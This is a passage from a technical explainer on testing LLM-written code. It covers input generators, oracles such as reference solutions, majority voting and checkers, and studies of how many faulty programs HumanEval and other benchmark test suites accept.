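The quality of the test depends on how the programmer describes the inputs and which property they choose. With a maximum of 7 instead of 15, the test above would always pass. The property is also incomplete, since a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. A programmer can instead require the output to match that of a reference solution, which turns the test into differential testing.

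### Failures that a generator can never trigger

A test generator that is too narrow cannot find failures outside its range. In 2008, members of a Python mailing list were discussing whether sets of whole numbers come out in ascending order, and Tim Chase tested this with sets made from 1,000 random numbers between 1 and 1,000. Booth (2008) pointed out in *Ordering python sets* that a set can come out of order only if at least one element is larger than the number of slots in the table that stores it. A thousand draws give about 632 different numbers, and Python's table for that many has more than 1,000 slots, so every number gets its own slot and the order is always right. A set containing only 8 and 1 would have been a better test.

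A generator can be too narrow even if all its inputs are valid. The binary search generator above uses each byte directly as a number, so it produces only numbers from 0 to 255. With a small fix for short byte sequences, it would pass all of DIFUZZI's checks, yet it could not expose a candidate that fails only on negative numbers. Branch coverage would reveal this gap only if the programs had separate code for negative numbers.

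Validity checks can also make a generator too narrow. If a validator for problem 58 wrongly rejected empty lists, no test would expose a candidate that crashes on one. DIFUZZI's validity check has a related risk because it relies on the reference solution. If the reference crashes on an empty list that the task allows, the check treats the list as invalid, and the model may repair the generator by removing empty lists. The fuzzer would then avoid the inputs on which the reference is wrong. This could happen because five of HumanEval's original reference solutions mishandled edge cases.

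Combining generators with different blind spots makes a missed fault less likely. For contest problems, Zhou and colleagues mix every possible small input with random ones, extreme ones and ones designed to make programs run slowly. For problem 58, passing every pair of numbers from 0 to 15 as both lists would certainly expose the fault.

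## Finding the right answer for a generated input

Running ChatGPT's function for problem 58 on every pair of numbers from 0 to 15 exposes its fault only if a person or program recognises that [8, 1] is wrong. A person can check a handful of outputs by hand, but not thousands. Software testers call the difficulty of judging outputs automatically the oracle problem. Every solution relies on an assumption, and its typical errors occur when that assumption fails.

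### Comparison with a reference solution

The usual way to find the right answer is to run a reference solution on the same input. This works if the reference is correct, the task allows the input, and only one output is right. A mistake in the reference, like those in HumanEval's original solutions, can cause the test to reject correct code and accept code with the same mistake.

Checking a generated test against several correct programs is safer than relying on one. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, built TC-Bench, a collection of 877 contest problems for comparing methods of generating tests. They found that a single correct program was not enough to validate a test, because it may return some output even for an input that the task rules out. Other correct programs often respond differently to such an input, and the disagreement reveals that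 it is invalid. But adding slow programs made good tests look defective, because those programs ran out of time on large, valid inputs. Luo and colleagues therefore check each test against eight correct submissions picked at random from the fastest ones.

Even a correct reference can reject a reasonable program if the task description is vague. MBPP's task 294 asks for the maximum value in a list that can mix whole numbers, decimals and text. The benchmark's tests count only whole numbers, so the expected answer for [3, 4.5, "x"] is 3. Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of either kind, here 4.5. The description supports 4.5 at least as well as 3. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated code auditors, found that descriptions often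 don't determine what the hidden tests require, so it uses "correct" only to mean that a program passes those tests.

### A slow solution that is easy to get right

If no trusted program is available, a person or a model can write a deliberately simple one that tries every possibility. Suppose the task is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A brute-force program checks every combination of items and keeps the most valuable one within the limit. It is slow, but a fast solution needs a clever algorithm that is easy to get wrong.

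A brute-force solution can only handle small inputs. Twenty items have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. A candidate that fails only on large inputs, for example because a total becomes too big for the variable that holds it, will therefore be a false accept. Despite its simplicity, the brute-force solution will also be wrong on small inputs if the model misreads the task, for example by allowing each item to be used twice.

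### Majority vote among sampled programs

Without a trusted program, an evaluator can sample several programs from a model, run them all on the same input and take a vote, treating the most common output as the right answer. This assumes that correct programs agree and that wrong ones fail in different ways.

Suppose each program independently has a 60% chance of being right on an input. A majority vote of 11 programs will then be right 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 will be right 98% of the time. But if the chance is only 40% and all the wrong programs give the same answer, adding programs makes the vote less accurate. A vote of 11 is then right 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

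Models often repeat the same mistake. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a program is given two strings, s and t. It must replace each question mark in s with a lowercase letter so that the letters of t appear in s in order, though not necessarily side by side, or report that this is impossible. GPT-4o solved the task in 7% of attempts, while 23% of its programs shared one wrong behaviour, so a vote would pick that behaviour over the correct one. These programs never moved on to the next letter of t in their main loop, so they reported that "ab??e" could not be made to contain "abcde".

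For this reason, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid a simple majority in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*. Their tool, AID, has a model repair the candidate and keeps the repaired versions that pass the existing tests. If any of these versions disagree with the candidate on a generated input, AID takes the most common output among the disagreeing versions as correct. With two repaired versions, 70% to 85% of the failing tests that AID reported were valid and exposed a real defect, depending on the dataset. The datasets consisted of buggy programs that had passed their original tests, which suits a method that rejects the candidate whenever a repaired version disagrees with it. If the candidate is correct, a single faulty repair is enough to cause a false reject.

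### Stated properties and crashes

A tester can also check conditions that every correct output must meet, as in property-based testing. For problem 58, the ascending-order check allows only one answer if the tester also checks that the output contains exactly the numbers common to both lists. When this method errs, it typically accepts incorrect code, because people and models tend to leave conditions out.

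Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write such conditions for the question-mark task. In 73% of attempts, it wrote a check that did not properly test whether an answer of "impossible" was correct, so the check accepted both the correct program and the common wrong one. In another task, the program had to select at least as many black balls as white ones. One generated program always selected equal numbers, and its output passed because the separately generated check contained the same faulty calculation.

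To make shared mistakes less likely, Dai and colleagues also ask the model to solve related problems that need different algorithms. For the question-mark task, one program lists every valid answer for given s and t. Another takes s and an answer and lists every t for which that answer is valid. If the two programs are consistent with each other, the list of valid answers is probably right and can be used to judge the original candidates. On two sets of contest problems, this approach raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16% compared with generated tests, generated conditions and rewording the task.

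The least demanding oracle looks only for crashes. It relies on correct programs never crashing on allowed inputs, which is nearly always true, but it misses programs that finish normally with the wrong answer. ChatGPT's function for problem 58 never crashes on lists of whole numbers, so this oracle would accept it however many lists the generator produced. In TC-Bench, one of the strongest test generators rejected 59% of the wrong programs because of a wrong output and only 3% because of a crash. The 3% figure somewhat understates the value of checking for crashes, because Luo and colleagues kept only submissions that the contest sites had marked as giving a wrong answer.

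Crashes are more informative in some programming languages than in others. A C program that reads past the end of an array may keep running with whatever value is there, but tools called sanitizers can stop it at that point. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), which analyses 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in generated code, uses compiled languages partly because Python hides whole classes of memory failures.

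### Checkers for tasks with several right answers

If s is "??" and t is "a", "aa" and "ab" are both right answers to the question-mark task. An evaluator that compares the candidate's output with a reference program's output would reject a correct program that returned the other answer. Voting has a similar problem, because correct programs can return several different answers while wrong programs return the same one.

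These tasks need a checker, a program that decides whether a particular output is acceptable. For the question-mark task, it could look like this:

```python
def check(s, t, answer, reference_answer):
    if answer is None:                             # candidate reports "impossible"
        return reference_answer is None
    if len(answer) != len(s):
        return False
    for old, new in zip(s, answer):
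        if not "a" <= new <= "z":
            return False
        if old != "?" and new != old:              # changed a letter it had to keep
            return False
    letters = iter(answer)
    return all(letter in letters for letter in t)  # letters of t occur in order
```

If the candidate returns a string, the checker can judge it without knowing the reference's answer. A claim that no answer exists is harder to check, so the checker relies on the reference for that. The checker can also show that the reference is wrong, if the reference reports "impossible" but the candidate returns a string that passes the checks.

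Checkers can have bugs too. *CodeHacker* (2026), a system for finding inputs that break contest submissions, had to refine the checkers for the 1,000 problems in its set that needed them, because the original, weaker checkers could give false verdicts. Many studies leave such problems out. Luo and colleagues removed 42 that needed special judging, including one that accepts any answer from 0.8 to 1.25 times the correct value. Much of the evidence on test generation therefore comes from tasks with a single right output, where the oracle problem is easier.

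### Valid tests with and without a known correct program

Luo and colleagues compared several of these oracles on the same problems. They count a test as valid if all the correct submissions pass it, and calculate the share of valid tests for each method:

- CRUX: the model writes the inputs and expected outputs directly.
- PSEUDO: the model writes inputs and ten solutions, and the most common output becomes the expected one.
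- ALGO: the model writes input generators and one brute-force solution.
- LiveCodeBench-style generation: the model writes generators for random and unusual inputs, and a known correct program supplies the outputs.

| Model | CRUX | PSEUDO | ALGO | LiveCodeBench-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 51% | 24% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 65% | 32% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking | 30% | 24% | 32% | 76% |
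| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 20% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen-Coder-Plus | 29% | 40% | 30% | 78% |

The method with a known correct program had the highest share of valid tests for seven of the eight models in the main comparison. PSEUDO did better for the other, Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking. Even with a correct program, between 22% and 53% of the tests were invalid. Models sometimes failed to build the inputs that a task required, and a correct program cannot give a meaningful answer to an invalid input. For one problem that needed a particular kind of connected graph, no method produced a valid input.

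ALGO's low figures are surprising, since a brute-force solution should be easier to write than a fast one. Luo and colleagues point out that PSEUDO takes a vote among ten sampled solutions, while ALGO relies on one, so the comparison is better evidence about these versions of the two methods than about voting and brute force in general.

These percentages measure how many tests are valid, not how well the tests catch wrong programs. A generator could score 100% by repeating one trivial test. With DeepSeek-V3, CRUX had a higher share of valid tests than ALGO, but its valid tests rejected fewer wrong programs. The measure may also favour easy tests, because a model that works out the answers itself is most likely to get the easy ones right.

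Invalid tests are also more harmful in practice than in this experiment. Luo and colleagues could use their correct submissions to discard invalid tests, but someone without a correct program can't, and a single wrong expected output can make a suite reject every correct candidate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write tests for programs with subtle bugs. When a program failed one of these tests, the test was wrong 93.7% of the time, usually because ChatGPT had worked out the wrong output.

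More recent results are better. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), a model wrote tests aimed at particular candidate programs, and the researchers compared the expected outputs with those of known solutions. Their figures imply that about 75% of the 1,039 tests they could check on APPS were valid, since the 134 valid tests that exposed errors were 17.1% of all valid tests. The share of valid tests was slightly lower on the harder CodeContests problems.

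### Incoherence: estimating error from disagreement

Disagreement between programs can show that something is wrong without showing which output is right. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a measurement. A model's incoherence on a task is the chance that two programs sampled independently from it give different outputs on an input drawn from a given generator. Its error is the chance that one sampled program gives a wrong output on such an input. Their main theorem relates the two:

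incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The chance of a disagreement is therefore at most the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong. Each of these chances equals the error, so the error is at least half the disagreement rate. If two programs disagree 12% of the time, for example, the error is at least 6%.

The theorem gives no upper limit on the error. Suppose that on some input a share e of the programs is wrong, and that all the wrong ones give the same answer. Two programs then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% whether a tenth or nine tenths of the programs are wrong, and zero if all of them are.

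Valentin and colleagues tested the method with 16 models on HumanEval and 426 MBPP tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task. A mutation-based generator like the one in EvalPlus produced 1,000 inputs. For each input, the researchers picked two of the ten programs at random and compared their outputs. They measured the error separately by comparing programs with the benchmark's reference solution.

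On average, incoherence was above zero for 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks that had some measured error. Ranking the models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them with the reference solutions, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 (1 means identical rankings). But agreement among the programs was weak evidence that they were right. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the mean error was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks.

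Sampling more programs helped more than adding inputs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, going from 10 to 50 programs raised the share of flawed tasks detected from 72% to 81%, while the cost of querying the model rose from about $9 to $44. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs raised the share detected by only 3 percentage points, and extra inputs cannot distinguish between programs that all make the same mistake.

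The method found 92% of the flawed HumanEval tasks for Llama 3 8B, a small model that was often wrong, but only 30% for the much stronger Claude 4 Opus. Model strength alone does not explain the difference, because the method found 75% for DeepSeek R1, whose error was only slightly higher than Opus's. Some of the tasks it missed may not have been flawed. If a benchmark's reference is faulty, correct programs will agree with each other but be counted as wrong.

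Richter and Papadakis looked for tasks on which all of a model's programs are wrong in the same way. With three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found this on more than 3% of HumanEval tasks, about 11% of MBPP tasks and 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. When the MBPP descriptions were made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the rate rose above 50% in some cases. A model's programs often all followed one interpretation of such a description instead of varying.

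Valentin and colleagues say that their method never reports an error where there is none. This follows from the theorem, but the theorem assumes that each input has exactly one right output. Two correct programs for the question-mark task can disagree, as can two correct binary searches on an unsorted list. The guarantee therefore requires valid inputs and a task with only one right output for each input, as does comparison with a reference.

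### Correct programs that generated tests reject

Since a candidate must pass every test, adding tests to a suite can turn an accept into a reject but never the reverse. The number of false accepts can therefore only fall or stay the same, and so can the number of correct programs accepted. A report that gives only the number of false accepts doesn't show how many correct programs the added tests rejected.

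Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, wanted to train models to write faster programs and needed stronger tests for CodeContests problems. For each problem, a model read the description and one human solution, then wrote up to ten input generators, each supplying 15 inputs. The researchers ran human solutions on these inputs and kept a set of 15 only if at least two solutions agreed on every output.

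They examined the effect on a random sample of 300 problems, 257 of which received generated tests. The results for those 257, before any further filtering, were:

| | Original tests | With generated tests | Problems where the share fell / stayed the same / rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of wrong programs accepted | 8.27% | 2.11% | 120 / 137 / 0 |
| Mean share of correct programs accepted | 99.99% | 89.98% | 134 / 121 / 2 |

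More problems lost correct solutions than improved at rejecting wrong ones. The two rises came from running times that varied between runs. With 50 correct and 50 wrong candidates, these averages would mean rejecting three more wrong programs and five more correct ones. Among the 134 problems that lost correct solutions, the median loss was 6.4 percentage points, but 20 lost more than 50 points.

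Some of the lost solutions deserved it. "Correct" here means that a solution had passed the original tests, which is also why the share starts so close to 100%. Chambon and colleagues discuss eight cases that they inspected by hand, from a smaller set of 50 problems:

- In one, the new tests removed 26 false accepts and rejected only three supposedly correct solutions, all of which had real bugs.
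- In another, 7% of the supposedly correct solutions failed because of real bugs that the original tests had missed.
- In a third, the generated inputs were so large that most correct solutions ran out of time, and the share accepted fell from 100% to 12%.
- In two others, some inputs broke the task's rules, and about half of the correct solutions failed.

Because they chose the cases to illustrate different outcomes, the cases do not show how common each cause is.

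Chambon and colleagues then filtered the tests. They marked a test for removal if more than 20% of the supposedly correct solutions ran out of time on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a different output. They also limited how many tests each problem could lose. They dropped a problem if more than a quarter of its correct solutions still failed the remaining tests, or if more than 5% of its wrong ones passed.

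These rules protect correct programs from bad tests, but they bring back the weakness of voting. If half of the human solutions share a mistake that the original tests missed, a valid test that exposes the mistake looks like a defective one. Chambon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always tell the two apart, and they drop the problem when removing a few tests does not resolve the conflict.

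## Wrong programs that pass the test suite and fail on generated inputs

Researchers measure what a hand-written test suite misses by taking programs that pass it and running them on generated inputs. The best-known such comparison dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available.

### HumanEval and HumanEval+

Liu and colleagues ran programs from 26 models on HumanEval's original tests, which average 9.6 per problem, and on HumanEval+, which averages 764. With one program per problem, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. The table shows five models' scores converted into numbers of programs out of 164. A program is counted as wrong if it fails HumanEval+.

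| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed HumanEval+ | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong programs that were accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 12% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 6% | 13% |
| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 19% | 8% |

The last column is the original tests' false accept rate, which depends heavily on the model. The original tests accepted 10 of the 120 wrong programs written by CodeGen-16B, the weakest of the five models, and 20 of the 39 written by GPT-4. Almost any test will often expose a weak model's mistakes, so a detection rate measured on its programs can greatly overstate how well a suite catches a strong model's mistakes.

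The effect of adding generated inputs also depends on how many programs are sampled per problem. ChatGPT's pass@100 fell only from 94.0% to 91.1%, because a hundred attempts at a problem usually included a correct program as well as any wrong ones that passed the original tests. StableLM, a much weaker model, lost about a quarter of its pass@100 score (15.8% to 11.9%), although its pass@1 hardly moved (2.7% to 2.6%). Many of the problems StableLM seemed to solve in a hundred attempts had been counted only because a few wrong programs passed the original tests.

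HumanEval+ also changed the ranking of models. On the original tests, ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beat Phind-CodeLlama by three problems, but on HumanEval+ it solved two fewer problems than WizardCoder and six fewer than Phind. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that weak tests can misrank models, but a lead of two problems in 164 could easily be chance. The reversals also appeared with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, but not with random sampling, where Phind beat ChatGPT and ChatGPT beat WizardCoder on both suites.

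### Scores of current models

Models now score far higher on HumanEval+. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which is mainly about agents for business software, also gave eight models five attempts at each HumanEval+ problem. Average scores ranged from 90.7% for OpenAI's o3-pro to 95.2% for Claude Opus 5, with GPT-6 Astra at 94.8%. The study does not report scores on the original tests, but no model can score above 100%, so the gap between the two suites is at most 4.8 points for Opus 5. That is at least 60% smaller than GPT-4's 12.2-point gap in 2023.

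Some of the improvement may come from memorisation, since the problems have been public for years. According to the notes on the EvalPlus leaderboard, model providers are responsible for keeping the problems out of their training data.

Smaller changes in the gap between HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores are hard to establish by comparing different studies. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o failed 25 of HumanEval's 164 problems, a score of 84.8%, but the model's published score on the stricter HumanEval+ is higher, at 87.2%. Prompt wording alone can affect scores more than the extra tests do. Across the 27 versions of the prompt tested in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), GPT-4o's HumanEval+ score ranged from 75.0% to 87.8%, and o3-mini's from 59.8% to 91.5%. Measuring the gap reliably requires running the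 same programs on both suites.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* examined programs by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which wrote two for each of 540 problems from HumanEval and MBPP. Of the 1,020 programs that passed the original tests, 110 (11%) failed the tests that EvalPlus had added. The rates for ChatGPT and GPT-4 were only slightly higher, at 13% and 14%, but they are not directly comparable because about 70% of Haiku's problems came from MBPP.

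The original tests accepted 65% of Haiku's 170 programs that failed the extended suite, an even higher share than for GPT-4. One likely reason is that Haiku had access to the original tests before writing its programs. A model with that access will seldom submit a program that fails the tests, so they have few errors left to catch.

### Rewrites that change what a program does

Dristi and Dwyer took the reference solutions to all 164 HumanEval problems, 100 MBPP problems and 100 APPS problems. They asked six models (CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen2.5-Coder, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o) to rewrite each program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler. They told the models to return the program unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely.

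This produced 364 × 6 × 2 = 4,368 rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer discarded 830 that timed out or did not compile, and compared the remaining 3,538 with the originals on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs each. They classified a rewrite as not equivalent if even one output differed, and 933 rewrites (26%) failed this test. The share ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Rewrites meant to simplify a program changed its behaviour about as often as those meant to speed it up.

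The researchers then ran the 933 changed programs on each benchmark's own tests:

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Rewrites compared | Changed behaviour | Changed behaviour but passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |
| Total | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (21.7%) |

One of the published sample sizes must be wrong, although the total is unaffected. Six models given two prompts for each of 100 APPS programs can produce at most 1,200 rewrites, not the reported 1,265.

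The false accept rate of 21.7% is the share of faulty rewrites that passed the tests. Faulty rewrites make up a smaller share of all accepted rewrites. If the 2,605 rewrites that matched their originals all passed the tests too, then 202 of the 2,807 accepted rewrites, or about 7%, changed the program's behaviour.

The extra tests on APPS made surprisingly little difference. Its 21 tests missed 22% of the changed programs, and MBPP's three missed 21.6%. If each test independently had a 40% chance of exposing any changed program, three tests would miss 21.6% of them, but 21 would miss only about 2 in 100,000.

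The most likely explanation is that changed programs differ greatly in how often they fail. If three quarters failed on every input and the rest on one input in a hundred, three tests would miss 24% of the programs and 21 tests would still miss 20%. The redundant tests and longer programs mentioned earlier may also contribute, along with the many APPS problems that have only two or three tests.

The false accept rate also depends on which rewrites the study counted. The 830 discarded rewrites probably include many that any test suite would reject, such as those that did not compile. If all 830 were faulty and the tests would have caught them, the false accept rate would be 11% (202 of 1,763 faulty rewrites).

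The study counted a rewrite as faulty only if fuzzing exposed the fault. A rewrite that failed a hand-written test but matched the original on every generated input counted as equivalent. The study therefore measures what the test suites miss but not what fuzzing misses, and its figures leave out faults that escaped both.

### Differences that fuzzing misses

The evaluation of DIFUZZI, the tool in which a language model writes the input generator, gives some evidence about the faults that fuzzing misses. Dristi and Dwyer took 50 problems from each of five benchmarks, three in Python and two in Java, and paired each reference solution with two other programs. One was a mutant, a copy of the reference with one small deliberate fault. The other was an independent solution, written by a human contestant for the CodeContests problems and by Qwen2.5-Coder for the others. Dristi and Dwyer ran these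 500 pairs on the benchmarks' own tests to find which pairs behaved differently.

They then checked how many of those differing pairs DIFUZZI could identify. For comparison, they used three language models as judges, giving each one the task description and both programs. Each judge scored the programs' similarity from 0 to 1, and any score below 1 counted as detecting a difference. The judges also had to supply counterexamples, which are inputs predicted to make the two programs give different outputs.

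| Method | Differing mutants detected | Other differing programs detected | Counterexamples that worked, other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUZZI | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 82% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 95% | 51% | 11% |

The results for independently written programs are more relevant to generated code, which seldom looks like a reference solution with one character changed. On the independently written programs, DIFUZZI's detection rate was 10 percentage points higher than the best judge's. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that the models did better on mutated programs because they had learned common types of mutation during training. A simpler possible explanation is that a single change is easy to find when two programs are otherwise identical.

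The table makes the judges look more accurate than they are because it omits how often they reported a difference between equivalent programs. Only 11% of Qwen's counterexamples for independently written programs worked, which suggests that some of its detections were guesses. DIFUZZI's counterexamples always work because it reports only inputs that produced different outputs when it ran the programs.

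DIFUZZI missed 8% of the independently written programs that differed from the reference. There were 250 such programs in total, so it missed at most 20. Hand-written tests did not necessarily expose these, because the benchmark suites in this experiment were large (a median of 944 tests for HumanEval+ and 201 for CodeContests) and most of their tests also came from generators. The 8% is therefore mostly evidence that one set of generated inputs can find differences that another misses.

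Some of these misses may not be errors, because many of the generated inputs in CodeContests are invalid. If two programs differ only on invalid inputs, they are equivalent for the task, and DIFUZZI correctly found no difference. Other misses probably occurred because the generator was too narrow or 1,000 inputs were too few.

Multiplying this 8% by the 21.7% from the refactoring study would not give a sound estimate of how many faulty programs both methods miss. The two studies used different programs and different suites, and both methods are likely to miss a fault that shows up on very few inputs.

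### Different outputs that are not mistakes

All of these studies count a program as wrong if it disagrees with the reference on a single input, but the task description does not always specify the correct output. Suppose a function turns a column number into a spreadsheet label, so that 1 gives A and 27 gives AA. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) points out that someone has to decide whether column 0 should raise an error or return an empty string. If the description does not mention it, either choice is defensible. A generator that changes numbers by 1 will soon try 0, and any program that handles it differently from the reference will fail.

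A contract like those in HumanEval+ can rule out column 0, but it does not help when the input is valid and only the expected output is unclear.

In *What Moves the Ceiling*, two language models reviewed the 110 Haiku programs that had passed the original tests but failed the added ones. For 68 of them (62%), both reviewers concluded that the task description did not determine the output the tests required. If they were right, only 42 of the 1,020 accepted programs (4%) were clearly wrong, rather than 110 (11%).

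That estimate is rough because no person reviewed the programs, one of the two reviewers was the agent that had run the study, and part of the result reversed an earlier classification of the same programs. It has some outside support from Richter and Papadakis, who had separately named twelve MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Haiku's programs passed the original tests and failed the added ones on 11 of these tasks, and the reviewers called 9 of the 11 undetermined.

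The number of independent failures is also smaller than 110, because the failures fall on only 56 problems. Haiku attempted every problem twice, and all 54 problems with such a failure in the second round also had one in the first.

GPT-6 Astra's failures on HumanEval+ were similarly concentrated in a few problems. It solved 155 of the 164 problems on all five attempts. On the other nine, 43 of its 45 attempts failed, although it rarely wrote the same program five times. Repeated failure on one problem can reflect a weakness in the model. Sharifloo and colleagues found that all six of their models failed a HumanEval problem about nested brackets because they treated it as a more familiar problem about balanced brackets. But a faulty test would produce the same pattern, as would a test that requires something the problem description doesn't state. *What Moves the Ceiling* found during setup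 that the reference solutions to two of its 542 problems failed their own extended tests.

The measured error rate can depend almost entirely on how much a task's description leaves out. In *Specification Grounding*, models wrote 45 valid programs for eight tasks that were algorithmically tricky but fully described, and none had a bug. The descriptions of four other tasks left out rules about invalid or unusual inputs, such as a minimum size. All 12 programs for those tasks broke at least one of the missing rules and counted as wrong. A user may well want those rules enforced, but the failures are due more to the incomplete descriptions than to any weakness in the models' ability to write code.

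Stronger models are not necessarily better at guessing unstated expectations. Sharifloo and colleagues describe a task that required going through the addresses in a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two addresses that networks conventionally reserve and failed the tests, while the generally weaker Llama 3.3 included every address and passed.

The refactoring study is less exposed to this problem because the original program defines the required behaviour, even where the task description is vague. Its results still depend on valid inputs, and a rewrite that changes behaviour can be better than the original. For example, the original HumanEval solution for checking dates rejects 31 December. A rewrite that corrected this mistake would pass all the original tests, but it would count as a faulty rewrite that they missed because it did not preserve the original behaviour.

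Most of these programs also come from models that newer ones outperform. The strongest model in the 2023 comparison was GPT-4, and the refactoring study used nothing stronger than GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Newer models would probably break a smaller share of the programs they rewrite than the 19% to 35% in the refactoring study. But the test suites might miss a larger share of the remaining faulty rewrites, just as HumanEval's original tests missed a larger share of GPT-4's wrong programs than of CodeGen-16B's.

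## Choosing a small set of tests: code coverage, seeded faults and known wrong programs

HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per problem, and most are redundant because other tests reject the same programs. A much smaller set could give nearly the same results, but choosing it requires a measure of how well tests separate correct programs from wrong ones. The usual measures are branch coverage, mutation score and the share of known wrong programs that the tests reject.

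### The three measures on problem 58

Branch coverage and mutation score need only a correct program, such as this solution to problem 58:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    found = set()
    for a in l1:
        for b in l2:
            if a == b:
                found.add(a)
    return sorted(found)
```

The original tests execute every branch of this program but accept ChatGPT's function, because coverage records that the last line ran, not whether removing the sorting would change the result.

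Mutation testing checks this kind of thing by inserting faults. A tool applies fixed rules to the correct program, each of which makes one small change, and runs the tests on every resulting mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. The mutation score is:

mutation score = (mutants killed) / (all mutants that some input could kill)

The score depends on the mutation rules. Suppose the only rule replaces the comparison `==` with `!=`, `<`, `>`, `<=` or `>=`. This gives five mutants, and the first original test kills them all, for a score of 100%. A second rule that removes sorting would change the last line to `return list(found)`. That mutant survives all four tests. In the first test, it adds 1, 653 and 5 to the set in that order. The number 653 takes slot 5, so CPython puts 5 in slot 2, and the elements happen to come out in ascending order.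 The score falls to five out of six, and the surviving mutant has almost the same fault as ChatGPT's function. Mutation testing would therefore have revealed the gap only with the second rule.

The denominator leaves out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program. For example, changing `found.add(a)` to `found.add(b)` makes no difference for whole numbers, because a and b are equal at that point. Equivalent mutants are hard to identify automatically. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) warns that equivalent and duplicate mutants add nothing to the evaluation, and that mutants are informative only if they resemble real bugs.

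Known wrong programs avoid that last difficulty because their faults are real. An evaluator collects programs that models or people have written, labels the wrong ones, and calculates what fraction of those the tests detect. This requires earlier attempts at the same task, and the fraction depends on which models or people wrote them.

No measure of this kind makes up for a test that checks too little of the result. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the returned list can execute every line and still accept a program that reorders the original.

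### Test selection as a set-cover problem

Each measure gives a list of requirements, such as executing a certain branch, killing a mutant or rejecting a wrong program. The task is to find the smallest subset of the tests that meets every requirement the full set meets, which is known as the set-cover problem.

The table shows three tests for problem 58 and four wrong programs. Each test consists of two lists.

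| Wrong program | A: [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | B: [5, 5] and [5] | C: [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's function | fails | passes | passes |
| Keeps repeats from the first list | passes | fails | passes |
| Returns the first list sorted | passes | fails | fails |
| Always returns an empty list | fails | fails | fails |

The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the test that meets the most unmet requirements. Here it picks B, which rejects three programs, and then A, which rejects ChatGPT's function, so test C is unnecessary. A single test with the lists [8, 8, 1, 2] and [8, 1] would reject all four programs, but the algorithm can only pick from tests that have already been generated.

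The greedy algorithm does not always find the smallest set. Suppose one test rejects wrong programs 1 to 3, another rejects 4 to 6, and a third rejects 2 to 5. The algorithm takes the third test first because it rejects four programs, and then needs both of the others, although those two alone would have been enough. With n requirements, it uses at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n times the minimum number of tests, which is about 5.2 times for 100 requirements. Evaluators accept this limitation because set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

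### HumanEval+ with 16 tests per problem

Liu and colleagues used the greedy algorithm to reduce HumanEval+ in four ways, selecting tests by branch coverage, by mutants killed, by wrong programs rejected, and by all three together. The wrong programs came from the models in their study, but when they evaluated a model, they left out its own programs. This matches the situation with a new model, whose mistakes would not be available in advance.

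The table shows the results for GPT-4. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows how many programs each test set rejects out of the 20 wrong ones that passed the original tests.

| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4's score | Wrong programs newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| Selected by branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Selected by mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
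| Selected by other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
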